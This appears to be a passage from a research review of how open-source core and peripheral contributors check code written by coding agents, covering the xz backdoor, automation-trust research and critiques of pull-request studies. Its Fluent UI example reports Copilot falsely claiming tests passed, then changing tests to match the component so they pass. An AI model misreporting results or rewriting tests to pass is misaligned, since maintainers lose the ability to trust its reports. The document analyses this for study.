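Some projects have written criteria for granting commit rights. *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (2024) analysed such policies from 43 projects and found that they covered communication and long-term participation as well as technical work. The policy of the backup program Kopia, quoted in *Governance in Practice* (2026), describes committers as people who have shown commitment to the project "through ongoing engagement with the community", and lets them make changes directly instead of submitting patches.

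These are reasonable criteria, because somebody who has spent two years fixing bugs and answering questions has probably learned how the software works. But the record is better evidence of competence than of intentions, since someone who wants permission to sabotage the project has the same reason to do this work as someone who wants to help.

Tsay and colleagues regarded past interaction with a project as a reliable signal because "participation cannot be easily faked". Building a false reputation through a long history of discussions and bug reports takes far more work than following a maintainer, which takes one click. An attacker who expects a large enough reward may still be willing to do that work.

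### The xz backdoor

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained the project largely alone for years. During 2022, several accounts with little other history complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan contributed useful work throughout this period, could commit directly by the end of the year, and was publishing releases by March 2023.

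In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to another computer. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive that Linux distributions downloaded, but not in the project's public repository.

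Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were using an unusual amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than normal. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, which he reported publicly on 29 March 2024. By then the affected versions had reached test and development editions of distributions such as Debian and Fedora, but not most of the stable editions that ordinary servers use.

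Jia Tan appears to have sought a trusted position to abuse it, and met the usual criteria by contributing useful patches over a long period and engaging steadily with the project. The backdoored release came about 28 months after the first patch. The pressure on Collin also helped Jia Tan gain the position, and it would have been less effective in a project with several active maintainers.

This case shows that a good record may be a poor guide to a contributor's next change if they built that record to prepare an attack. One case can't show how often this happens, and any count would miss undiscovered attacks. Honest contributors are presumably the great majority, and their records remain useful evidence of skill.

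Stricter review would have been of limited help. Requiring a second reviewer for every change would have left Collin, who was already overstretched, to read everything Jia Tan wrote. Even a perfect reading of the repository would have missed the activating script, which was only in the release archive. Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed it, and so could building releases automatically from the public code. Both checks work the same way regardless of who prepared the release.

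## What the older research predicts about checking agent-written code

The studies of Apache, Mozilla and early GitHub covered code that people wrote themselves, but they suggest three predictions about agentic changes. First, core contributors would check their own agents' code more carefully than peripheral contributors, because they know the project and have to maintain it. Second, colleagues would check core contributors' agentic changes less, because insiders have long been exempt from some reviews. Third, reviewers would catch most of what peripheral contributors miss, adding to core contributors' workload. Research on autopilots and other automation suggests a fourth prediction, that people who use a mostly reliable tool for a long time check it less, whatever their standing in a project.

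### Knowledge and upkeep

Core contributors usually know which parts of a project break easily, and they have to repair whatever goes wrong after a merge. If both facts affect how people behave, core contributors should check their agents' code more than peripheral contributors do.

Maintainers can have a large incentive to read an agent's change. In the earlier login system example, reading it saved time on average because faults took so long to clean up. That saving goes to the maintainers who would do the cleanup, not to a contributor who never returns. Such contributors' only selfish reason to read the code is that a reviewer might otherwise reject it, though many presumably read it anyway because they want the fix to work.

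The effect of knowledge is harder to predict. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, describes a study of a navigation aid for drivers. When the aid made errors, trust and reliance fell more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A core contributor working on a module they wrote is much like the driver in a familiar city, and should become wary of an agent sooner after it makes a mistake than someone who knows the code less well.

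But knowledge also makes checking faster. A maintainer may spot a fault in two minutes that a newcomer would miss in an hour, so researchers should compare whether people read, ran or corrected the code, not how long they spent on it.

If core contributors tested and corrected their agents' code no more often than peripheral contributors did on changes of similar size and risk, that would count against this prediction. Researchers could also compare how closely one person checks agents' code in different parts of a project. The prediction implies that Farid, who owns a third of the invented project's code, will check an agent's changes to his module more closely than its changes elsewhere. If he is equally careful everywhere, his care more likely comes from a cautious temperament than from knowing the code or having to maintain it.

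### Privilege

Many projects allowed core contributors to add code before anyone else had reviewed it. If they keep this exemption for agent-written code, other people will check their agent-written changes less often than those of peripheral contributors.

It is unclear whether the exemption should carry over to agent-written code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes trust in code review as traditionally resting on interpersonal knowledge, shared context and identifiable contributors. Colleagues trust Ben, who runs the invented project, because they have seen years of Ben's code. That record is some evidence of how well Ben would check an agent's work, but little evidence about the agent. Reviewers seem to agree. In the survey of 239 practitioners behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, respondents put less emphasis on an author's track record and familiarity with the code when judging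 AI-authored pull requests than when judging human-authored ones.

However, the exemption doesn't depend on anyone making this judgement again. In projects that don't require approvals, it could remain just because nobody changed the settings.

This prediction would fail if other people reviewed core and peripheral contributors' agentic changes equally often in projects that let core contributors merge without outside approval. Projects that require outside approval for every change can't be used to test it. If the gap in outside review between the two groups were much smaller for agentic changes than for human-written ones, projects would appear to have partly withdrawn core contributors' exemption.

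Upkeep predicts that core contributors' changes get more checking, and privilege predicts that they get less. Both can be true, because upkeep concerns checking by the person who instructed the agent and privilege concerns checking by their colleagues. Suppose agents produce 100 faulty changes for core contributors and 100 for peripheral ones. Core contributors catch 70 of theirs before review, and peripheral contributors catch 30. Reviewers then look at only a fifth of the core contributors' remaining faulty changes and catch the faults in half of those, but they look at all of the peripheral contributors' remaining ones and catch the faults in 60%.

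| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes the agents produce | 100 | 100 |
| Faults the instructing person catches | 70 | 30 |
| Faults a reviewer catches | 3 | 42 |
| Faults that reach the project | 27 | 28 |

Counting only outside reviews would suggest that core contributors' changes were dangerously unchecked, while counting only people's corrections to their own agents' code would suggest that peripheral contributors were careless. A count of faults after the merge would show almost no difference between the two groups.

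The two kinds of checking are not fully interchangeable, though. Someone who misunderstood a bug when writing the instruction will probably still misunderstand it when reading the agent's code, but a colleague might not.

### Gatekeeping

Most peripheral contributors can't merge their own changes. If reviewers have the time and skill to find faults, an outsider who trusts an agent's code too much should rarely damage the project. That misplaced trust should instead create extra work for core contributors, with more rejections, more rounds of comments and longer queues.

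Outsiders may also check less because they know a reviewer will look. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over a pump to either an automatic controller or what they thought was another person. Participants' decisions depended on somewhat different things in the two cases, possibly because they felt fully responsible when working with a machine but felt that they shared responsibility with a human partner. If the same is true of code, a contributor who expects a review may feel only partly responsible for the result, while a maintainer who merges alone may feel wholly responsible. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment about a pump, but it gives another reason to expect core contributors to check more.

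Reviewing outsiders' code used to be a limited amount of work because people could write only so much, and even large numbers of casual contributors made few of the commits. Coding agents remove much of that limit. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), one maintainer reported that their project had stopped assigning issues, and another said theirs had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. These accounts are good evidence of a burden on maintainers, but they don't show that reviewers catch the faults, because maintainers can't complain about faults that nobody has noticed.

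Gatekeeping would be a poor description if outsiders' agent-written changes caused more faults after merging than core contributors' changes of similar difficulty. It would also be wrong if outsiders' excessive trust in agents created no extra work for reviewers.

### Effort as a signal

Reviewers can't give every stranger's pull request the same attention, so they have often used visible effort to decide who deserves more. A clear explanation and a well-tested patch suggested that a newcomer was careful and might be worth teaching.

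In his 1973 theory of signalling, the economist Michael Spence argued that a signal is informative when it is easier to produce for people who have the quality in question. A tidy, tested patch can signal care in this way. Suppose 50 careful and 50 careless newcomers are thinking of contributing to a project. Such a patch takes a careful person three hours and a careless one twelve, so 40 of the careful people send one and only five of the careless do. About 89% of tidy patches then come from careful people. If an agent can produce a tidy patch for anybody in ten minutes, all 100 newcomers may send one, and the share from careful people would fall to 50%. The maintainer would then have more than twice as many patches to read, and their tidiness would no longer help in choosing between them.

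The best measurements of this effect come from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, tailoring an application to the job by one standard deviation more helped an applicant as much as lowering their price by $26. Tailored applications reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. After language models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. In the paper's model of a market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

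In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website after it introduced a tool that wrote applications. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, including for applications written without the tool. The correlation between an applicant's reputation score and a reply rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues suggest that such a shift may favour established workers over newcomers. The same could happen in open source, where maintainers may give a newcomer who writes every line by hand no more credit than one who used an agent, and may rely more on names they recognise.

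Reputation may also be a poor replacement for the lost signal. Galdin and Silbert estimated that workers' observable characteristics, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in their ability. The comparison with open source is imperfect, because an employer sees only a letter while a maintainer can run the code. If maintainers have time to do that, losing the signal adds to their work more than it reduces what they can learn about the code.

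A newcomer's effort was also a sign of promise. Maintainers in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* said that newcomers' mistakes used to show what they had misunderstood, so maintainers could help them. One said that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots". Reviewers teach newcomers partly so that some will become maintainers, and that teaching is harder to justify if the reviewer can't tell whether anyone is learning.

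Some signals are still fairly hard to fake, such as explaining a design decision or responding well to criticism. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said they judged newcomers with AI-authored changes more by visible participation in the current review than by reputation alone, which is more encouraging for newcomers than the evidence from Freelancer.com. But agents can also reply to review comments, so this signal may weaken too. Mistakenly turning away sincere newcomers also does harm. About 30% of the quasi-contributors whom Steinmacher and colleagues surveyed said that a rejected pull request had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

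When agents make code easier to produce, maintainers have to work harder to decide what to merge. If they respond by checking strangers' patches more closely and familiar contributors' patches less, they also add to the advantage core contributors already have, even though a tidy patch from a core contributor is no better evidence of effort than one from a stranger.

### Complacency

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent (a machine or another person) will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. It can be too high, too low or too general. For example, a maintainer might correctly believe that an agent is good on average but give its changes to documentation and password handling the same quick look.

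Over-trust can sustain itself because people monitor a trusted machine less, see fewer of its faults, and may then trust it even more. This might happen even if they check perfectly at first. If one agent-written change in fifty is faulty, about two out of three people will see no fault in their first twenty changes. They may then read the next twenty less closely, miss a fault, and count that change as another success.

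In the experiments Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor an automated system noticed almost all its failures, but people who also had other tasks missed many more when the system was highly reliable. Researchers got the same results with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Expertise may therefore give core contributors little protection, and they tend to have a lot of other work competing for their attention.

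Experience can make people rely on automation less or more. Drivers who knew the city lost trust in a faulty navigation aid more readily, but Lee and See also describe a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. A core contributor may know the project well, as those drivers knew the city, and also be used to the tool, as the pilots were. If core contributors also started using agents earlier, researchers who recorded only whether someone was core or peripheral could mistake complacency from longer use for an effect of being core.

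There are several reasons to be careful with this prediction:

- Checking less can be sensible when faults are rare and cheap to fix, and Lee and See cite a similar argument about monitoring machines.
- Trust falls after faults, and people tend to give a machine's worst behaviour a lot of weight. One bad merge might undo months of growing complacency.
- Attitudes are a poor guide to monitoring. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.
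- A pilot has to notice a failure as it happens, while a pull request waits until somebody has time to read it.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. They suggested helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI-assisted review, but not for this one. In a flight simulation from the automation research, people detected failures substantially better after taking over a monitoring task by hand for ten minutes. Reviewing an occasional change without AI might have a similar effect.

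Reviewers' skill could decline along with their attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes a feedback loop in which shallow reviews give people fewer chances to learn, which makes them worse at reviewing later. This theory comes from practitioners' opinions, so it is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding.

If people checked just as much after hundreds of agentic changes as after their first few, that would be evidence against complacency, provided the risk of the changes and the reliability of the agent stayed the same. If they checked less only on the kinds of change the agent handles well, they would have learned where it is reliable rather than become complacent.

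| Prediction | Whose checking to observe | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and upkeep | People who instruct agents | Core contributors test and correct their agents' code more often than peripheral contributors do |
| Privilege | Their colleagues | Fewer of core contributors' agentic changes have a review by another person |
| Gatekeeping | Reviewers of outsiders' changes | Outsiders' agentic changes bring more rejections and rounds of comments, but no more faults after merging |
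| Complacency | Anyone who uses an agent | Checking falls as tool experience grows, even on changes where the agent often fails |

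## The direct test: 9,427 pull requests written by agents

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) were the first to directly compare how core and peripheral contributors handle agents' code. Their study, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined 9,427 agentic pull requests. They released it in January and presented it in April at Mining Software Repositories, a conference for research based on projects' records, with the same total and main findings. Core contributors corrected their agents' code slightly more often than peripheral contributors did and were less likely to merge it without any automatic checks, as the prediction about knowledge and upkeep implies. But the people the study calls peripheral merged nearly all of their accepted changes themselves, and the score that classified them as peripheral depends heavily on project size.

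### How the study worked

The pull requests came from 1,391 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. Four agents wrote them (Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Cursor), and the data run to August 2025. Copilot's agent launched that May, so its users had at most a few months' experience with it. The study therefore can't show whether people become complacent after long use.

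Cynthia and colleagues measured a person's experience in a repository as the share of its closed pull requests that the person had written or reviewed. Someone who had written 10 and reviewed 20 out of 100 would score 30%. The researchers set the cutoff for core developers at the 80th percentile of the whole sample, which gave 390 core and 1,311 peripheral developers.

This score has two advantages over counting commits. It gives credit for reviewing, so someone like Chloe, who does most of the reviewing in the invented project but writes little, can count as core. The researchers also chose their sample so the score would reflect experience from before people used agents, which should stop a newcomer from becoming core by having an agent write a hundred changes.

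For accepted pull requests, the researchers looked for review comments, commits a person had added after the agent's first submission, and CI results. Agents usually leave a mark on their commits, such as an account name or a co-author line, and the researchers treated unmarked commits as human.

### What core and peripheral developers did

| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic pull requests accepted or rejected | 1,456 | 7,971 |
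| Accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Accepted ones that went into the main branch | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Median review comments | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepted ones that a developer changed before the merge | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Self-merges with no CI checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| Self-merges with every CI check passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |

The median developer in both groups had two agentic pull requests. The mean was 6.1 for peripheral developers and 3.7 for core ones, because some peripheral developers used agents heavily. Core developers used agents most often for tests and documentation, which made up 42.7% of their accepted agentic pull requests. Peripheral developers divided theirs almost evenly among tests, documentation, new features and bug fixes.

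The difference in review comments is hard to interpret. Only 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests (22%) had any review comments, so a median across all of them would be zero. The reported medians of 3.6 and 2.0 must therefore leave out most of the sample. A median of whole numbers can't be 3.6, so the figure is presumably based on averages, perhaps one for each developer. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.28, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen core value would be higher than a randomly chosen peripheral one 64% of the time.

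The share of each group's pull requests that had any comments also matters. If 15% of core developers' pull requests had four comments each, 30% of peripheral developers' had two each, and the rest had none, both groups would average 0.6 comments per pull request.

The researchers also read 340 comments. About 25% of core developers' comments and 18% of peripheral developers' were about whether the code worked correctly. More than half of each group's comments were about how easy the code would be to maintain. The mix of topics did not differ significantly between the groups.

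Changes to the agent's code are better evidence of checking, since people usually have to read or run code before they can correct it. The gap of 4.8 percentage points is too large to be chance if the pull requests are independent. In one case, Copilot reorganised the files of a website for cryptocurrency users in eight commits, and the result failed the project's checks. A core developer then made 19 commits to repair it and undid one of Copilot's commits. Such large repairs were unusual, and the size of people's edits did not differ significantly between the groups.

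It is unclear how many accepted pull requests people changed. Cynthia and colleagues describe finding 4,339 with developer changes (64% of accepted pull requests), but their results count only 1,653 (24%). The larger number may be a count of commits. They also note that they could have missed edits made by force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history.

The largest relative difference between the groups was in merges without any CI checks, which peripheral developers made at 1.7 times the rate of core developers. This accounts for much of the gap in how often pull requests passed every check, because a pull request without checks can't pass them. Among pull requests with at least one check, about 58% of core developers' and 53% of peripheral developers' passed every check, which reduces the gap from 8.1 percentage points to 4.4.

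Even those percentages are uncertain. Cynthia and colleagues count CI as successful only if every check has the result "success", and as failed otherwise. Under that rule, successes, failures and pull requests without checks should add up to 100%, but the totals are 78.9% for core developers and 82.2% for peripheral ones. The rest may be pull requests with cancelled or skipped checks. If most of those checks didn't indicate a problem with the code, the true pass rates could be well above those in the table.

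A pass rate near 50% is also less bad than it sounds, because a pull request counts as failing if any one of its checks fails. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 99,930 runs of automatic jobs on agentic pull requests and found that about 75% succeeded. If a pull request had three such runs and their results were independent, all three would succeed only 42% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because real runs tend to fail together and people often fix early failures before merging.

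### The Fluent UI example

Cynthia and colleagues illustrate incomplete checking with a pull request in Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of buttons, menus and other interface parts. A peripheral contributor asked Copilot to convert a set of interface tests. The first attempt failed CI, and the contributor pointed this out. Copilot made another commit and replied that all the tests now passed, but CI still failed. The contributor gave it a little guidance and, after two more attempts, told it again that the tests were failing. Copilot then changed the tests to match what the component actually did, and they passed. The contributor accepted the pull request while two integration checks, which test how parts of the software work together, were still failing.

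This contributor noticed that Copilot's report of success was false and sent the work back several times, so they can't have trusted it blindly. The bigger risk came at the end, when a test was changed to match the software. That is correct if the test was out of date, but it hides a fault if the software was wrong, and telling which requires some knowledge of the component. Ignoring the two failed checks may also have been reasonable, since the researchers acknowledge that people sometimes merge when a failure is unrelated to the change.

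The paper's example of a core developer involved an easier problem. Copilot had fixed a page that did not keep the user's chosen view, but its code failed a formatting check. The developer corrected the formatting, tidied the tests and merged the change once everything passed. A careless developer might have done the same, because formatting usually takes minutes to fix, while a failed integration test can take hours to trace.

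The Fluent UI contributor also had more authority than "peripheral" suggests. According to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, written during the agent's trial period, Copilot responds only to comments from people with write access. Anyone who could direct Copilot through comments in Fluent UI therefore had the basic permission needed to merge there.

### Peripheral developers with merge rights

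For the CI comparison, Cynthia and colleagues kept only the pull requests that the same person had requested and merged. This left 1,018 of the 1,060 accepted pull requests from core developers (96%) and 5,319 of the 5,759 from peripheral developers (92%). Everyone in the comparison, including the peripheral developers, could therefore merge pull requests.

The restriction makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because the developer whose status the researchers measured also decided to merge. Differences in merge rights, which usually complicate comparisons of core and peripheral contributors, therefore can't explain why peripheral developers merged more changes without checks.

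But we can learn little from this result about outsiders who use agents, because the comparison excludes everyone without merge rights. Cynthia and colleagues recommend that newcomers write changes themselves before relying on agents, and suggest that peripheral contributors who use agents heavily may be compensating for gaps in their skills. This may be good advice for newcomers, but people with merge rights often aren't newcomers.

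For the same reason, the CI results can't show whether maintainers catch faults that outsiders miss. That would require pull requests where someone other than the submitter decided whether to merge, and only 482 of the accepted ones (42 from core developers and 440 from peripheral developers) fell outside the restriction. Some of those may also have been self-merges. *Collaborator or Assistant? (2026)* points out that GitHub's records often credit a merge to a general-purpose bot, which could hide who made it.

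Because so many of these pull requests were self-merged, their acceptance rates mostly show how often people kept what they had asked an agent to write, whereas acceptance in older research usually involved a reviewer's opinion of someone else's work. Core and peripheral developers kept the agent's work equally often, about 72% of the time. This doesn't show that maintainers treated the two groups' agentic changes alike, because maintainers other than the requester seldom made the decision.

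Cynthia and colleagues see gatekeeping in the sense that more of the core developers' changes went into the main branch, and they suggest that a contributor's reputation still influences what gets in. This explanation doesn't fit well with self-merging, since someone merging their own change isn't judging it by their own reputation. Projects also organise their branches differently. Some collect changes on a development branch for weeks before moving them to the main one, so their contributors merge fewer changes directly into main whatever their standing.

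### Project size and the experience score

The score measures a person's share of a project's pull requests, and a large share is much easier to reach in a small project. The following example uses four invented developers and assumes that a score of 20% is enough to be core.

| Person | Closed pull requests in the project | Written | Reviewed | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi, a long-time maintainer of a web framework | 20,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 10% | Peripheral |
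| Lena, who fixed four bugs in the framework | 20,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.02% | Peripheral |
| Marta, who runs a small tool | 50 | 25 | 10 | 70% | Core |
| Nils, who sometimes helps Marta | 50 | 9 | 3 | 24% | Core |

Kofi is classed as peripheral, like Lena, even though he has worked on 2,000 pull requests and Nils, who is classed as core, has worked on only 12. If the framework had six maintainers as active as Kofi, all six would be peripheral, and the project might have no core contributors.

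Researchers could avoid this by ranking people within each project, which would put Kofi near the top of the framework's contributors. The ranking would need to include everyone who contributes to the project, even people who never use agents, because the sample has too few developers per project. It has 1,701 developers in 1,391 repositories, or about 1.2 per repository. If each developer belongs to one repository, at least 1,081 repositories have only one developer in the sample, and at most 310 could have both a core developer and a peripheral one. The study therefore mostly compares people in different projects, with different tests, rules and amounts of traffic.

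Cynthia and colleagues accept that their score may misclassify a few people, but expect the effect to be negligible because both groups are large. A large sample doesn't remove this kind of error, because maintainers like Kofi will be in the wrong group however many there are.

It is hard to tell whether project size makes the difference in checking between core and peripheral developers look larger or smaller than it is. Small projects probably lack CI more often than large ones. If most of the core developers ran small projects, that would have raised their rate of merging without checks, and the difference between the two groups in projects with similar CI would be larger than the study found.

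The share of pull requests that pass every check may be biased in the other direction. If each check independently passes 97% of the time, all checks will pass on 86% of changes in a project with five checks, but on only 40% in a project with thirty. A careful maintainer of a large project could therefore have a worse record than a careless owner of a small one. The averages only weakly support this explanation, because core developers' pull requests had only slightly more checks than peripheral developers' (9.3 versus 8.1). But those averages could hide wide variation and may include the pull requests with no checks.

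In this study, "core" may therefore mean something more specific, such as having a large share of the responsibility for a fairly small project. These contributors would have a good reason to run the tests, because they would probably have to fix whatever broke. That fits the idea that people check code more when they have to maintain it, but it would not show that long-standing maintainers of large projects check more than other contributors to those projects.

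### Why a merged change may have no checks

In a repository without CI, every pull request is merged without automated checks, however careful the person merging is. The most useful comparison would therefore include only repositories where CI had run on other recent pull requests.

The target branch matters too, because projects often run CI only on pull requests to the main branch and test other branches later. In this study, 22.2% of peripheral developers' accepted changes went to other branches, compared with 14.2% of core developers'. This 8.0-point gap is almost the same size as the 7.9-point gap in merges without checks.

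This may be a coincidence, but the choice of branch could plausibly explain much of the difference. For example, suppose both groups ran no checks at the same rates, on 5% of their changes to the main branch and 50% of their changes to other branches. The overall share of changes with no checks would then be 11.4% for core developers and 15.0% for peripheral developers. That gap of 3.6 points is nearly half the real one. Breaking down the CI results by branch would show how much of the difference the choice of branch explains.

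A few heavy users could also account for much of the gap, because the study counts each pull request equally. Peripheral developers made about 1,016 self-merges without checks. If seven of them had each made 60 such merges in projects without CI, removing those seven would lower the peripheral rate from 19.1% to 12.2%, close to the core rate of 11.2%. Nobody has shown that such people exist in the data, but the large difference between the mean and median number of pull requests makes it possible. The gap is about six times its standard error if all the pull requests are treated as independent, but that calculation is misleading if a few people submitted many of them.

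Task type is a less convincing explanation for why core developers had fewer merges without checks than peripheral developers. Projects often skip tests for documentation changes, but documentation made up a slightly larger share of core developers' agentic pull requests than of peripheral developers'. That should have given core developers more merges without checks.

### GitHub's rules for agents' pull requests

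Some missing checks may be due to GitHub's rule that a person must approve CI on Copilot's changes before it runs. The rule dates from the agent's launch in May 2025 (Hipolito, 2025, *GitHub debuts Copilot agent to boost coding with secure oversight*), so it was in force during the part of the study that covers Copilot. Developers could still merge a change without approving CI, unless the project required checks to pass.

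The rule applies to Copilot's changes regardless of who asked for them. GitHub said in March 2026 that it treats Copilot "like an outside contributor", so even a project's founder has to approve the automatic jobs by default. Other agents can avoid this step. For example, people often run Claude Code on their own computers and open the pull request from their own account. If peripheral developers used Copilot more than core developers did, that alone could have led to more of their pull requests being merged without checks. In an earlier hand inspection of merged pull requests, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* found large differences in visible feedback between Copilot and Codex, so combining the agents could also affect the results on review.

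When a person must approve checks before they run on Copilot's changes, a completed check is weak evidence that someone looked at the code, because GitHub advises people to inspect it first. Projects have been able to turn this approval step off since March 2026. In those that do, more of Copilot's changes should have test results, but the results will no longer suggest that anyone looked at the code. GitHub warns that without the step, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository.

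A different rule affected pull requests opened by github-actions[bot], an account that projects use for automated changes. Until June 2026, these pull requests could not run CI, and people could accidentally merge them without tests, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). They can now run CI if someone with write access approves. If a project's agent had opened pull requests through this account in 2025, their checks would have been missing because of a platform limit, not because a developer chose to skip them.

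GitHub's rules on approving a change have been stricter than its rules on merging one. According to GitHub, at the launch in May 2025, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request could not approve it. GitHub has since allowed that person to approve it, but the approval still doesn't count toward the required number. *Where Accountability Lives (2026)*, which maps who is responsible for each step of an agent's work, reports that GitHub uses the restriction to preserve the controls that projects expect from requiring approvals.

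In a project that requires one approval, both versions of the rule have the same effect. Someone else must approve the change, but the person who asked for it can still merge it. The researchers included self-merges from projects with and without this requirement, so their sample probably mixes self-merges that a colleague had approved with ones that a single person decided on alone.

Repeating the study on newer data would be harder, because a recorded approval or merge is now weaker evidence of what a person did. According to GitHub, Copilot's approval can now count toward the required number if administrators allow it, although, like a human reviewer's, it lapses if anyone adds new commits. *Where Accountability Lives* also describes an option called "agent merge" in the Copilot app, but GitHub states on its page about the agent's risks that a human must merge its work. The most likely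 reading is that the agent can merge on a user's instruction once the project's other rules are met.

### Comparing agents' code with people's own

The study includes no pull requests that the same developers wrote themselves, so it can't establish whether peripheral developers trusted agents too much or were simply in the habit of merging without CI.

Interpreting the 19.1% figure requires knowing how often the same people merged their own handwritten changes without checks. If they did so 19% of the time, the agent would have made no difference, and the cause would probably be the project or the person. A rate of 8% would mean they became less careful when an agent wrote the code, and over-trust would be a plausible explanation. A rate of 30% would suggest they were more careful with agents' code than with their own.

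Comparing each developer's handwritten changes with their agentic ones would also remove much of the effect of project size. Kofi's framework and Marta's tool each have the same tests whether a person or an agent writes the change. Researchers would still have to match changes by size, purpose and branch, because people may give agents easier work. They could then check whether the difference between handwritten and agentic changes was larger for peripheral developers than for core ones.

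Even that comparison would measure only how much people checked, not whether they checked enough. If the changes merged without CI were mostly typo fixes and small edits to instructions, and hardly any needed repair later, the peripheral developers who merged them may have judged the risk correctly.

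## Studies using code ownership and commit activity

Two 2026 studies of the public dataset AIDev seem to disagree about who gets AI-assisted code into a project most easily. In the first, which measured experience by code ownership, pull requests from people who owned none of the project's existing code merged most often and drew the least feedback. In the second, which measured experience by commits across GitHub, less experienced developers' pull requests merged less often and drew more comments. Nearly all the merged pull requests were merged by the person who had opened them, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

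### The AIDev dataset

Li and colleagues built the AIDev dataset by searching GitHub for traces of five coding agents, such as Codex's branch names, Devin's account name, or a line naming Claude as co-author. The dataset holds 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025. Most research uses a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because only this subset includes comments, reviews and commits.

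Codex, which launched in May 2025, opened 65% of the curated pull requests, so much of the data comes from people's first weeks with a new tool. Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the person who started them. The recorded submitter can therefore be either a person or an agent.

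A few projects also supply much of the data. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,403 merged pull requests in five common programming languages. A single repository, mochilang/mochi, supplied 39.3% of them, and the two largest together supplied 57.5%. This spoiled one of the pilot studies, which mostly measured mochi because 12 of the 13 pull requests with the least healthy code came from it.

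A later release runs to October 2025 and is less dominated by Codex. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) reports that Codex opened 49.6% of the 71,677 pull requests in that release.

### Code ownership

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared AI-assisted pull requests with 174,567 human-written ones from AIDev's repositories over the same period. To measure ownership, they took each project's code as it stood just before its first AI-assisted pull request and found who had last edited each line. A person's score was their share of the lines in each file, added up over all files. They then divided people into non-owners, who had no lines, and the lower-scoring and higher-scoring halves of the owners.

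Fixing the date this way stops people from becoming owners through code that an agent wrote for them. But anyone who joined the project later counts as a non-owner, however much they contributed.

The figures below are calculated from the paper's counts. The AI-assisted rows cover only pull requests opened from people's own accounts, and feedback from bots or the submitter is excluded.

| | Non-owners | Lower half of owners | Upper half of owners |
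|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-assisted** | | | |
| Merged | 84.8% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| Merged ones with no feedback from another person | 86.8% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Average days to merge | 0.18 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| **Human-written** | | | |
| Merged | 78.4% | 86.0% | 89.7% |
| Merged ones with no feedback from another person | 23.0% | 23.0% | 14.7% |
| Average reviews of merged ones | 5.52 | 4.76 | 4.98 |

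Non-owners had the lowest merge rate and the most reviews for human-written code, much as outsiders did before coding agents. For AI-assisted code, they had the highest merge rate, and 11,817 of their 13,618 merged pull requests received no feedback from anyone else. Gao and colleagues conclude that people with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

The averages overstate the reversal. Non-owners' human-written pull requests had the most reviews on average, but they were also more likely to merge with no feedback than those of the upper half of owners. Reviewers evidently gave some non-owners a lot of attention and others none.

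By contrast, only 83 of the 4,751 merged pull requests from agents' own accounts had no human feedback. Part of this difference comes from how the study counted feedback. It excluded comments by the submitter, so a person's comment on their own Codex pull request didn't count, while the same person's comment on a Copilot pull request counted as feedback from someone else.

### Commit activity

In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied 22,953 pull requests by 1,719 people. They divided each person's total commits on GitHub by the age of their account, then used this rate to split the people into a more active half and a less active half.

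Compared with the more active half, the less active half's pull requests had:
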